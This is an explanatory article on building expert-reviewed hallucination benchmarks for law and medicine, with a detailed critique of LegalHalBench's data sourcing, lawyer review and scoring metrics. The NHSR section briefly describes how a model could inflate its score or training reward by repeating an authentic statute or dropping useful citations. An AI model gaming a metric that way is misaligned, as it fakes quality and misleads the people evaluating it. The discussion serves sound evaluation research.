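# How hallucination benchmarks for law and medicine are built with expert review

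## What a hallucination benchmark consists of

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text by predicting what is likely to come next. The text is usually fluent whether or not it is true. A hallucination is a statement in that text that is false, invented or unsupported by the source it should be based on. A hallucination benchmark is a fixed set of test items for measuring how often models produce such statements, or how well a checking system catches them. Benchmarks for law and medicine need lawyers or physicians to write or correct the material, because a mistake in the answer key affects every score that depends on it.

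### Two standards of error

Alansari and Luqman (2025), in their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define hallucination as fluent content that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence". This definition covers two tests. Factuality is whether a statement is true, and faithfulness is whether a particular source, such as a document in the prompt or a case that the answer cites, supports it. In the survey's example, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she finished the manuscript in 1797. The date may well be right, but it fails the faithfulness test if the source does not contain it.

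A legal example shows more sharply that a statement can be true without being supported by its source. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of commercial legal research tools, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) consider the statement that the U.S. Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The statement is true, and a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 Supreme Court decision that recognised the right, supports it. A citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a 1966 decision about police questioning, does not, because *Miranda* contains nothing about marriage. Magesh and colleagues call the statement with the *Miranda* citation "misgrounded" and count it as a hallucination. They count the statement with no citation as merely incomplete, because it makes no false claim about a source.

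Conversely, an answer can follow its source and still misstate the law. One of the tools answered a question about abortion law by relying on a real case that no court had overturned, but that case described the standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

The same sentence can pass one benchmark and fail another. *Mycelium*, a comparison of hallucination benchmarks (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), therefore treats hallucination as a property of a whole set-up, not of a model alone. The set-up includes the input, the output, the evidence available and the unit that someone checks.

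### What one item contains

A typical item has a question, a source, a reference answer or label, and a scoring rule. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives an example with all four. In the question, someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The source is Rule 4(a)(1) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, which sets a deadline of 30 days for ordinary civil cases in paragraph (A) and 60 days for cases where a federal agency is a party in paragraph (B). The reference answer is therefore 60 days.

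The scoring rule matters most when a model answers "yes, 30 days" and cites paragraph (A). A rule that checks only whether the cited provision exists or is on topic will pass this answer, and only a rule that compares the conclusion with the user's facts will fail it. Taranukhin and Shwartz want every legal item to record the jurisdiction, the date, the stage of the proceedings and the standing of each source, so that a grader can make that comparison. They tried their scheme on 18 answers they wrote themselves, which shows that the labels are workable but doesn't measure how often real systems fail.

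### Answering benchmarks and detector benchmarks

In an answering benchmark, models answer the questions and graders check the answers for hallucinations. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) is an early legal study that later datasets drew on. The researchers asked four models about randomly sampled U.S. federal cases, with questions such as which court decided a case and who wrote the majority opinion. They compared the answers with existing case records and found hallucination rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. These figures are for models from 2023 and are now out of date.

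Newer models make fewer citation errors, but the problem has not gone away. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 legal drafting prompts. About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were fabricated or mismatched, compared with 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. This test is narrower than the one Dahl and colleagues used, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites hallucinations in prominent law firms' court filings as late as April 2026.

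In a detector benchmark, the system under test judges whether text is sound or hallucinated instead of answering legal or medical questions. The makers have already labelled the text, but the system doesn't see the labels. Liu and colleagues also built a benchmark of this kind, in which systems look for bad citations in excerpts from legal briefs. Some of its entries are model answers from the study by Dahl and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues checked again by hand. Answers collected for an answering benchmark can therefore be reused in a detector benchmark once someone has labelled them.

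The phrase "hallucination detection" blurs this distinction, because grading an answering benchmark also involves detecting hallucinations. A hallucination rate of 20% on an answering benchmark means that the model hallucinated in a fifth of its answers, whereas a detection rate of 20% on a detector benchmark means that the checker missed four fifths of the errors it was given. The detection rate does not measure how often any model makes those errors.

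### Checking claim by claim

A long answer may contain one error among many sound statements, and a single verdict on the whole answer does not show what proportion of it is wrong. Many researchers therefore split answers into claims. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) defines a claim as a minimal factual statement that can be verified on its own. The paper studies retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search first finds documents and the model then answers from them.

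A benchmark's hallucination rate depends heavily on whether it counts claims or answers. One system, which combined keyword search with GPT-5, answered 149 questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Only 1.5% of its claims were hallucinated, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one hallucinated claim. The system averaged about 18 claims per answer. If each claim had an independent 1.5% chance of being hallucinated, the chance of at least one in an answer would be 1 − 0.985^18, or about 24%, which is close to the observed rate. Other things being equal, longer answers are more likely to contain a hallucination. Magesh and colleagues noticed the same effect in 2024, when the tool with the longest answers also hallucinated most.

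Das and colleagues count a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicts it or fails to support it, and they report contradicted claims separately because they consider them more serious. A benchmark that counts only contradicted claims applies a looser standard, even though it also calls these errors hallucinations.

The result also depends on how the checker splits the answer into claims. In the appeal example, Rule 4 supports the claim "ordinary civil appeals are due in 30 days" but not "your appeal is due in 30 days". A checker that extracts only the first claim will miss the bad advice. This is one reason Belikova and Rykov warn against comparing claim-level scores from benchmarks that split answers differently.

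### LLM judges, and how to measure a checker

Expert checking is slow and expensive, so many benchmarks use an LLM judge, a second model that grades how well the answer under test matches the reference answer. A judge is itself a detector, so the standard measures for detectors apply to it.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, compared its judge with human raters. Scaled to 1,000 answers, the result was:

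| | Humans: correct | Humans: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: correct** | 612 | 9 |
| **Judge: wrong** | 108 | 271 |

Suppose the task is to find wrong answers, and the human verdict is taken as the truth. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong. The judge flagged 379 answers, and 271 of them were wrong, so its precision is 71.5%. Recall is the share of wrong answers that the judge flagged. It flagged 271 of the 280 wrong answers, so its recall is 96.8%.

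F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here gives 82%. It is low if either precision or recall is low. A judge that flagged every answer would have perfect recall, but its precision would be 28% and its F1 only 44%. F1 also depends on what the makers decide to look for. If the task were to find *correct* answers, the same table would give an F1 of 91%.

The formula also gives precision when recall and F1 are known. Liu and colleagues report that their best system, a GPT-5 agent with access to legal search tools, reached a recall of 84.4% and an F1 of 55.0%. These figures imply a precision of about 41%, so more than half of its alarms were false.

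Cohen's kappa measures how far two graders agree beyond what chance would produce. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. In the table, the judge and the humans agree on 88.3% of answers. The judge passed 62.1% of all answers and the humans passed 72.0%, so if each had passed answers at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.621 × 0.720 + 0.379 × 0.280, or 55.3%. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Here that is (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), or 0.74.

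Raw agreement can overstate how reliable graders are, because some of it happens by chance. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) had three models sort grading criteria into types. The models agreed 80% of the time, but chance would have produced 65% agreement, so their kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.43 (in a variant for more than two graders). Human graders in the study by Magesh and colleagues agreed on 85.4% of a sample of responses, with a kappa of 0.77. Their kappa is higher than that of the judge in the table, although their raw agreement is lower, because they chose among three labels and were less likely to agree by chance.

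Whether an LLM judge is good enough seems to depend on the task. In *LexPilot* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of legal consultations, the judge matched the experts' agreed labels 93.0% of the time on one narrowly defined grading task (kappa 0.86), while two legal experts agreed with each other 96.0% of the time (kappa 0.92). An LLM judge did worse on open-ended legal writing in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025), which tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's public procurement tribunal. No model passed the part that requires candidates to draft a judgment, and the LLM judge's assessments often differed from those of the official examining committee. Taranukhin and Shwartz would let an LLM judge propose labels but want an expert to confirm them wherever a mistake could make the user miss a deadline or lose a right.

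### Why law and medicine need experts

An invented legal reference looks just like a real one. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The volume and page exist, but the case printed there is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A lay annotator has no reason to suspect such a citation, or a made-up section number in a statute. Courts have observed that people who represent themselves often do not know that AI can invent cases, and that they lack the commercial databases needed to check.

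The right answer also depends on place and time. "Undue burden" was the correct test for abortion restrictions in the United States until 2022 and is wrong now. A reviewer has to know which jurisdiction and date the question assumes. A reference answer that was right when a lawyer approved it can become wrong when the law changes.

Experts sometimes disagree with each other. In HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, physicians judge whether a model's response meets a stated criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. The odds of disagreement were more than twice as high when the question lacked context or was ambiguous, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Fuller questions might therefore reduce disagreement, though probably not by much, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

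Benchmark makers usually resolve disagreements between reviewers by adjudication, in which the reviewers discuss the case or another expert decides. Where the law is unsettled, Taranukhin and Shwartz prefer to record the disagreement, because a forced consensus would penalise a model for correctly reporting that authorities conflict. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) ask benchmark makers to disclose how many annotators they used, what expertise the annotators had and how often they disagreed. Without this information, outsiders can hardly judge how much to trust the expert review.

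Expertise probably matters more for writing the reference answer than for comparing other answers with it. The two human raters in *Beyond Case Law* had no specialised legal training, but they reached a kappa of 0.88 with each other because they had the relevant legal documents and an official answer written by someone qualified.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, argue that experts should take part from the start, and their own trial shows what can go wrong otherwise. They used automatic hallucination metrics to score answers to medical questions from a physician and from GPT-3.5, and the physician scored as hallucinating more than GPT-3.5. He had answered as doctors talk to patients, listing possibilities and citing nothing, and when the researchers pressed him for a source he said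 "med school". The scoring rule was at fault, because nobody had adapted it to the way physicians speak.

Few projects can easily spare the time all this takes. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that a benchmark of just 250 prompts in a narrow area of law would take 125 to 250 expert hours, not counting the preparation of sources and guidelines.

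## LegalHalBench: questions from a law firm's consultations and criminal judgments

LegalHalBench is an answering benchmark of 1,988 questions about Chinese law. Hu, Gan and colleagues built it at Zhejiang University, mainly to test a training method that teaches models to cite real statutes (*Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*, 2025). Each item has a question, the statutes that apply and a reference answer. About 70% of the questions came from people who contacted a law firm. The rest came from criminal judgments and were processed very differently.

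| | Civil | Criminal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions** | 1,384 | 604 | 1,988 |
| **Legal provisions covered** | 750 | 85 | 835 |
| **Average length of question** | 173 | 299 | 211 |
| **Average length of answer** | 471 | 295 | 418 |

Hu and colleagues give no unit for the lengths, which are probably in Chinese characters. They chose the areas of law based on how common each was in an earlier dataset of real Chinese legal questions. The areas are inheritance, road traffic, marriage, tort liability, property, lending and crime, so the scores are little evidence of performance in other areas, such as tax or patents.

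Some of the area labels, such as "Marriage Law" and "Inheritance Law", are the names of statutes that China's Civil Code replaced in January 2021. They may be only subject headings, since another label, "Lending Law", is not the name of any Chinese statute. But the paper doesn't date the law that the reference answers apply, so users have to check which version it is.

### From a client's enquiry to a reference answer

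Most of the civil questions came from phone consultations and online enquiries at a law firm. The team dropped questions shorter than 20 words and reworded unclear ones to make them answerable, presumably before anyone worked on the answers. GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, drafted an answer to each question. Legal experts reviewed and corrected the drafts, and legal professionals supplied the authoritative statutes to include in them.

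An invented example shows what each step does. One person writes to the firm, "My friend won't pay me back. What now?" This question is too short, and the team drops it. Another person phones to say that she lent a friend 50,000 yuan ages ago, that he signed something, that he keeps making excuses, and that she wants it back with a bit on top. Someone on the team rewrites her question:

> In March 2023 I lent a friend 50,000 yuan. He signed an IOU that gives no repayment date and does not mention interest. Can I demand repayment, and can I claim interest?

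In GPT-4-turbo's draft answer, the friend must repay within a reasonable time once she demands the money, and he owes interest at the bank rate from the day of the loan. The repayment rule is right under Article 675 of the Civil Code, but the claim about interest is wrong because, under Article 680, a loan is interest-free if the contract does not mention interest. A lawyer corrects the error about interest, and the two articles become the item's reference statutes.

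The lawyers probably had to replace many of the citations in the real drafts. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4-turbo may fabricate statutes, and when they later ran GPT-4o on the finished benchmark, only 16% of the statutes it cited had the right name, number and text. Software could not have replaced the citations reliably. For their training data, the team automatically replaced doubtful statutes with the most similar real ones from a database. They tested this method on 100 questions whose statutes existing models could not get fully right, and three legal practitioners judged the new statute correct in 74% to 84% of cases, depending on which model had written the answer.

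The filtering and rewording make the questions easier than the ones clients ask. The caller in the example did not say when she made the loan or whether the paper mentioned interest, and a lawyer on the phone would have asked. The benchmark version includes these facts, and the words "does not mention interest" point directly to the rule in Article 680. A model that tends to guess missing facts, for example by assuming that the friend had agreed to pay 5%, does not need to guess here. LegalHalBench therefore probably understates how often models would hallucinate on clients' own wording. This is an inference from the method, because Hu and colleagues do not report how many questions they dropped or reworded.

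Evidence from medicine suggests that incomplete questions are common, and people who phone a law firm may well leave out as much as patients do. *Using large language model to guide patients* describes patients who ask for a COVID-19 antiviral without saying when their symptoms began, which the doctor needs to know to decide whether they are eligible. It also cites a review of 5 million patient messages in which about 30% of threads ran to three or more messages, though not every extra message is a request for missing facts. AI drafts seem to handle incomplete questions badly. In *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, Shryock reports on a Dartmouth study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors, in which AI-drafted replies frequently skipped follow-up questions.

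Rewording unclear questions probably made LegalHalBench's answer key more reliable, because nobody can write a single correct answer to a question that leaves out the deciding fact. The physicians who graded HealthBench also disagreed more often when the question lacked context. But the reworded questions no longer test whether a model detects missing information.

### From a judgment to a question and its answer

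Chinese criminal judgments follow a fixed layout, so Hu and colleagues could split them up with regular expressions, which are search patterns that match text by its form. They took the question from sections such as "Defendant's Basic Information" and "Facts of the Prosecution". The answer comes from sections such as "Court's Opinion" and "Judgment", and includes the legal articles and the outcome. They then combined the extracted text with their own instruction.

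Suppose a judgment opens with the details of a defendant, Li, a courier born in 1990. The prosecution's section states that in June 2022 he took a phone worth 4,200 yuan from a shop counter. The court finds him guilty of theft under Article 264 of the Criminal Law and notes that he turned himself in, which allows a lighter sentence under Article 67. It sentences him to six months in prison and a fine of 2,000 yuan. The search patterns extract the text under each heading. The question consists of Li's details, the account of the theft and an instruction such as "State the offence, the applicable articles and the sentence." The court's reasoning and the sentence become the reference answer.

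This route needs no draft or legal research, and the answer has a court's authority. But the question contains the prosecution's allegations, while the answer rests on the court's findings, a flaw the example was built to show. Li's surrender appears only in the court's opinion, so a model that sees only the question has no reason to cite Article 67, which the reference answer cites. Chinese courts convict nearly all defendants, so the allegations and findings probably agree on guilt in almost every case, but they can still differ on details that affect the sentence. Hu and colleagues do not mention checking for such mismatches.

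A question may also reveal too much of its answer. The prosecution's part of a Chinese judgment often ends by naming the offence and the article the defendant is accused of breaking, and the search patterns may have copied that sentence into the question. Even if they didn't, the prosecutor has already selected the legally relevant facts, such as the value of the phone, and left out most of the rest. A worried relative of Li's would describe the case very differently. Models may also have seen some of these judgments in training, since Chinese courts have published many online.

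The sentence imposed is the weakest part of a criminal reference answer. For a theft of this size, Article 264 allows anything from a fine alone to three years in prison. Another court might have given Li eight months, and a model that gave that answer would differ from the reference without having invented any law. The offence and the articles test hallucination much better, because courts have far less room to differ on them.

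Courts also make mistakes, so a judgment is not always a correct answer. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had ruled for the creditor by default, usually because the debtor had not responded. In 4% of the cases, defects should have prevented the judgment, and in 10%, inconsistencies should have reduced the sum. They therefore relied on trained law students to label every case instead of treating the court's decisions as correct. These error rates do not carry over to Chinese criminal trials, because the Los Angeles staff had about four minutes per case and usually nobody argued the debtor's side. The errors are still a reason to have a lawyer read at least a sample of the extracted answers.

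The criminal part is also narrow, with about seven questions per provision, compared with fewer than two in the civil part. A model that knows a few dozen articles on common crimes could do well on the criminal questions, but the civil ones require much broader knowledge.

### Six lawyers and 200 hours

Four lawyers reviewed and refined the answers, and two senior lawyers then made a final check. Hu and colleagues report that the work took over 200 hours of lawyers' time in total and cost about $111 in GPT-4-turbo fees. They anonymised the data by replacing names and other sensitive details with third-person references, and masked discriminatory passages with asterisks.

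The paper is inconsistent about what the lawyers reviewed. According to the appendix on costs, GPT-4-turbo answered all 1,988 questions and the lawyers then refined its responses. According to the main text, the answers to the 604 criminal questions came directly from the judgments. The appendix may be imprecise about the total, or GPT-4-turbo may have answered the criminal questions and the team then discarded its answers or merged them with the court's text. The criminal answers are much shorter than the civil ones, which is consistent with extraction from the judgments but does not prove it. If the model did contribute to the criminal answers, they have less of a court's authority than the main text implies.

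The inconsistency also affects the estimate of how much time the lawyers spent on each answer. Two hundred hours averages about 6 minutes per answer if they reviewed all 1,988, or about 9 minutes if they reviewed only the 1,384 civil answers. The true averages are slightly higher, because the total was "over" 200 hours. Taranukhin and Shwartz's estimate for a carefully documented legal benchmark works out to 30 to 60 minutes per prompt.

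Those 6 to 9 minutes cover both rounds of review. If all six lawyers had read every civil answer, each would have had less than a minute and a half per item, barely enough to read the question and answer. They presumably divided the work, with one lawyer refining each answer and a senior colleague reviewing it. In that case, no two lawyers judged the same draft independently, so inter-annotator agreement could not be calculated. Hu and colleagues report none for the reference answers.

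Agreement figures would have been useful, because trained reviewers disagree even on fairly concrete legal questions. In the Los Angeles audit, law students followed written guidelines to mark whether each case met requirements such as proof of the debtor's last known address. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 on the five requirements for which Worledge and colleagues could calculate it. They thought agreement could be better, so they collected a third independent label for every case and took the majority. Free-form legal advice leaves more room for disagreement than these yes-or-no questions.

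The paper also doesn't report how many drafts the lawyers changed, or how heavily, so readers can't tell how much of the answer key is the lawyers' work and how much is GPT-4-turbo's. Hu and colleagues did report a quality check of their *training* data. Three lawyers examined 100 samples and rejected any that had a wrong provision, unhelpful advice or little practical use, and fewer than 4% failed. The paper reports no similar check of the benchmark's reference answers, where an error would matter more.

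### What may survive when lawyers correct a draft

A lawyer who corrects a draft starts from the model's choice of points, their order and their wording. In the loan example, the lawyer corrected the draft's wrong claim that interest was due from the day of the loan. But neither version mentioned that, under the Supreme People's Court's rules on private lending, a lender can claim interest from the day repayment becomes overdue, even if the contract mentions none. The corrected answer contains no false statement about the loan, but it leaves the caller unaware that she may be able to get some interest.

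*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, separates errors of commission, such as an invented citation, from errors of omission, such as a missed authority. A reviewer can check the first kind against the record. Nothing in the text points to the second kind, so a reviewer has to redo the research to find it, and nine minutes is not much time for that. An omission in a reference answer can also count against a better model. If the reference answer leaves out overdue interest, a model that mentions it makes a true claim that the reference answer does not support.

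Reviewers may also accept plainly wrong statements because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Nobody has measured it for the lawyers who worked on LegalHalBench, so the evidence has to come from other settings.

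Expertise alone does not stop people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, so the drop is probably larger than it would be for lawyers told to look for mistakes.

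Reviewers are more likely to miss errors that are hard to see. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. They caught 82% of simple slips, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong table cell, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the rules for what counts as an emission. Every participant saw suggestions, so the study does not show how many mistakes the suggestions caused. Lawyers know the law far better than crowdworkers know emissions rules, but a wrong article number in a draft is probably still easier for them to catch than a subtle misreading of the right article.

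Beck and colleagues also found that people made fewer corrections when they had to supply the right value themselves. Accuracy did not suffer, because they also made fewer needless corrections. Lawyers who refine a draft are always in this position, because they can only flag a bad paragraph by writing a better one.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports the experiment most relevant to benchmark makers. Crowdworkers assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations about health and vaccines, some unaided and others with labels suggested by GPT-4. The experiment used an early release of GPT-4-turbo, the model that drafted LegalHalBench's civil answers. The researchers then scored GPT-4 against the labels chosen by a majority in each group. Its F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions.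 The model was the same in both cases, and its score rose because the labels had moved closer to its suggestions.

Shared suggestions can also make reviewers look more reliable than they are. When annotators worked unaided, all five chose only 8% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed. When the interface highlighted GPT-4's proposals in advance, all five chose 38%. If LegalHalBench's lawyers had all started from the same draft, high agreement among them would therefore have been only weak evidence of quality.

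Schroeder and colleagues used a subjective task, and they leave open whether experts would follow the suggestions as closely. Most legal questions in LegalHalBench have firmer answers. But if some of the effect carries over, models that write and reason like GPT-4-turbo would have an advantage on the civil questions, including the models that Hu and colleagues trained, because GPT-4-turbo also wrote the answers in their training data.

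Other evidence is more favourable to correcting drafts. Worledge and colleagues had 66 law students review debt cases, half of them with recommendations from an AI assistant. The assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about 26% faster. They accepted some wrong recommendations on questions that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They had up to 10 minutes per case, close to the time LegalHalBench's lawyers may have had per answer. However, the assistant backed its recommendations with quotations from the case file, which the students could check in seconds, and Hu and colleagues describe nothing similar for GPT-4-turbo's drafts. The students also answered yes-or-no questions, where an omission is much easier to notice than in a page of advice.

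Review removes many serious errors in medicine as well. *For the record*, a review of voice tools for clinical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in machine-transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If LegalHalBench's lawyers removed the same proportion of serious errors, and if half of the 1,384 civil drafts had contained one, about 85 faulty answers would have remained before the senior lawyers' check. The half is an assumption, because the real share is unknown. *For the record* also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

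Experts may also write better answers when they start from a draft. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, doctors in OpenAI's HealthBench tests improved the answers of models from September 2024 by editing them, while doctors who wrote without an AI answer scored lowest. By April 2025, the unedited answers of newer models outscored the physicians'. A model scored the answers, and its scores may have been biased toward the long, complete answers that models tend to write. Still, the result is a fair reason not to assume that LegalHalBench would be better if the lawyers had written everything themselves.

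Style probably survives correction more easily than substance. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies to patients' messages. Physicians with access to AI drafts sent significantly longer replies, and in the examples they kept the drafts' pleasantries but made substantive edits. In an example from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, the physician left the first paragraph of the draft unchanged and added details about the patient to the second.

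LegalHalBench's reference answers probably keep more of GPT-4-turbo's text than studies of draft replies to patients would suggest, because its lawyers were asked to refine the drafts, while the clinicians in those studies could ignore them. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study in a Dutch-speaking setting, 100 clinicians sent 919 messages and started from the draft in 58% of cases. Only 43% of those messages, or about a quarter of all messages sent, kept more than a tenth of the draft's text. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise found that clinicians in real-world pilots made little use of drafts and nearly always had to edit them.

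The evidence suggests that the lawyers corrected most invented statutes, which are easy to look up and which the team expected. They probably missed more of the omissions and had little reason to change the structure or style.

A fairly simple test would show directly what the reviewers left out of LegalHalBench's published reference answers. Lawyers would answer a sample of the civil questions without seeing the drafts, then compare their answers with the reference answers. The comparison could use the method in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), which splits a clinician's reply into sentences and looks for matching content in a model's draft. Sentences with no match count as expected additions, and material found only in the draft counts as expected deletions.

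## LegalHalBench: how answers are scored against the references

For LegalHalBench's three hallucination metrics, Hu and colleagues check a model's citations and advice against statutes and the question. They use the wording of the reference answers only for separate scores of how similar two answers are. A leftover GPT-4-turbo phrase in a reference answer can therefore change only the similarity scores, but a wrong reference statute can change the hallucination scores.

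The metrics target five kinds of error:

- **Incorrect law name:** the answer calls the Clean Air Act the "Air Protection Act".
- **Incorrect number:** the answer cites Section 302 when it should cite Section 303.
- **Fabricated provision:** the answer cites an article that does not exist.
- **Irrelevant citation:** the provision is real but has no bearing on the question, such as a road safety rule in a dispute about inheritance.
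- **Advice that contradicts the law:** the answer recommends something that the law prohibits.

The Non-Hallucinated Statute Rate covers wrong names, wrong numbers and fabricated provisions. The Statute Relevance Rate covers irrelevant citations, and Legal Claim Truthfulness covers bad advice. The list has no category for outdated law.

### Non-Hallucinated Statute Rate

The Non-Hallucinated Statute Rate (NHSR) is a simple proportion:

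NHSR = statutes with the right name, number and text / all statutes extracted from the answers

The calculation has three steps:

1. Search patterns extract the name, number and text of each statute in the answer. If they fail, an LLM such as GPT-4-turbo does the extraction.
2. SimBERT, a model that represents passages as vectors so that a computer can compare their meaning, finds the provision in a database of real statutes that is most similar to the extracted text.
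3. Fixed rules compare the two. The statute passes if the number is the same, the name is an accepted name for that law, and the quotation contains the whole text of the real provision.

Suppose a model answers the question about the 50,000-yuan loan and cites three articles of the Civil Code. It quotes Article 680, on interest, exactly. It quotes Article 675, on repayment, but calls it Article 674. It also mentions that Article 676 makes late borrowers pay interest, without quoting that article.

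| Citation | Extracted? | Name | Number | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Article 680, quoted in full** | Yes | Right | Right | Right | Passes |
| **Article 675, labelled 674** | Yes | Right | Wrong | Right | Hallucinated |
| **Article 676, not quoted** | No | – | – | – | Ignored |

The NHSR is 1/2. Article 676 doesn't count because the extraction prompt includes an instruction for the LLM to ignore any statute that appears without its text. This is unfortunate, because the point about late payment is correct and may be the most useful one for the lender. Because of the same instruction, some invented articles go unpenalized. The Civil Code has only 1,260 articles, but an answer can cite "Article 1300 of the Civil Code" without lowering its score if it doesn't quote the article.

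NHSR is therefore largely a test of reciting statutes word for word. Article 680 has three paragraphs, and a lawyer would probably quote only the one that matters to this lender, which covers contracts that do not mention interest. If the database stores whole articles, that quotation would fail, and so would an accurate paraphrase. But the printed rule requires only that the quotation contain the real text, so a model could quote Article 680 in full, add an invented sentence at the end, and pass.

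Hu and colleagues are strict because users often want a provision verbatim. But a model can raise its NHSR without giving better advice. If the model in the example left out the misnumbered article, its NHSR would rise from 50% to 100%, although the lender would no longer learn the repayment rule. If it instead quoted Article 680 twice, its NHSR would rise to 2/3. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, describes this weakness in a similar measure used there as a training reward. A model could raise its reward by repeating one authentic statute, without applying the law any better.

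### Which statutes count as correct

The paper describes the comparison in two ways. In the main text, a statute must match the "golden reference statute", which suggests the statutes that lawyers attached to the question. In the appendix, the software searches a database of real statutes. The appendix is probably right, because it also notes that a statute can pass NHSR and still have little to do with the question, which would be unlikely if only the lawyers' statutes counted.

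On this reading, a model that answers the loan question by perfectly quoting road traffic law gets full marks on NHSR. The advantage is that a model also gets credit for citing a suitable statute that the lawyers overlooked.

Whether a citation passes can therefore depend on which laws are in the database. Before 2021, the repayment rule now in Article 675 was in Article 206 of the Contract Law, in almost the same words. A model that quotes the old article exactly will pass if the database still includes the Contract Law. If the database doesn't, the closest match will be Article 675, and the old citation will fail because its name and number are different. Hu and colleagues do not say which versions of the laws their database holds.

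A later paper, *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026), shows how large this effect can be. Researchers checked the same model outputs against two versions of a database, built about ten weeks apart from the same national registry of laws. The measured hallucination rate was 15–21% with one version and 0.1–1.1% with the other, and the ranking of the four systems changed. NHSR has more conditions than a check of whether a citation exists, so a fuller database might not change it as much. Still, an NHSR score means little unless the reader knows which database was used.

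### Statute Relevance Rate

An LLM judge scores each statute from 0 to 10, and the Statute Relevance Rate is the average of these scores. The judge gets one of two prompts, depending on whether the statute passed the NHSR check.

If the statute passed, the judge decides how well it answers the user's question. A statute that answers the question directly gets 10, one that offers some help gets 5, and an unrelated one gets 0. If the statute failed, the judge compares it with a reference law instead. It gets 10 if it is an excerpt from that law or if its content falls within the law's scope without any obvious contradiction, and 0 if it is unrelated or contradictory. (The paper prints the two prompts in the opposite order from its description, but the descriptions fit only this way round.)

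The second prompt partly offsets NHSR's strictness. The misnumbered quotation of Article 675 fails NHSR, but its text is right, so it should get 10 for relevance if Article 675 is the reference law. The lawyer's one-paragraph quotation from Article 680 should also get 10.

However, the two prompts measure different things, and the mix of prompts used varies widely between models. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, failed the NHSR check on over 99% of its statutes, so the judge compared nearly all of them with a reference law. The best model that Hu and colleagues trained passed on 38%, and for those statutes the judge considered the question. The gap between two models' relevance scores may partly reflect which prompt tends to give higher scores.

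### Legal Claim Truthfulness

To measure truthfulness, Hu and colleagues extract the advice from a model's answer and have GPT-4-turbo compare it with a reference statute, presumably one the lawyers supplied. GPT-4-turbo gives a score from 0 to 5, which they double and average over the answers. The prompt does not define a score of 2.

| Judge's score | Doubled | Relation between the advice and the statute |
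|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | The statute explicitly prohibits the advice |
| **1** | 2 | The advice partly contradicts the statute |
| **3** | 6 | The statute neither supports nor contradicts the advice |
| **4** | 8 | The statute supports the advice mildly or indirectly |
| **5** | 10 | The statute directly supports the advice, or the advice explicitly mentions the statute |

Advice with no support in the statute still gets 6 out of 10. A model that tells the lender to talk things over with her friend gets 6 because no article on loans forbids it. A model that invented a requirement to register the loan with her local council would also get 6, as long as the reference statute said nothing about registration. In the GDPR study by Das and colleagues, an unsupported claim like this counts as a hallucination.

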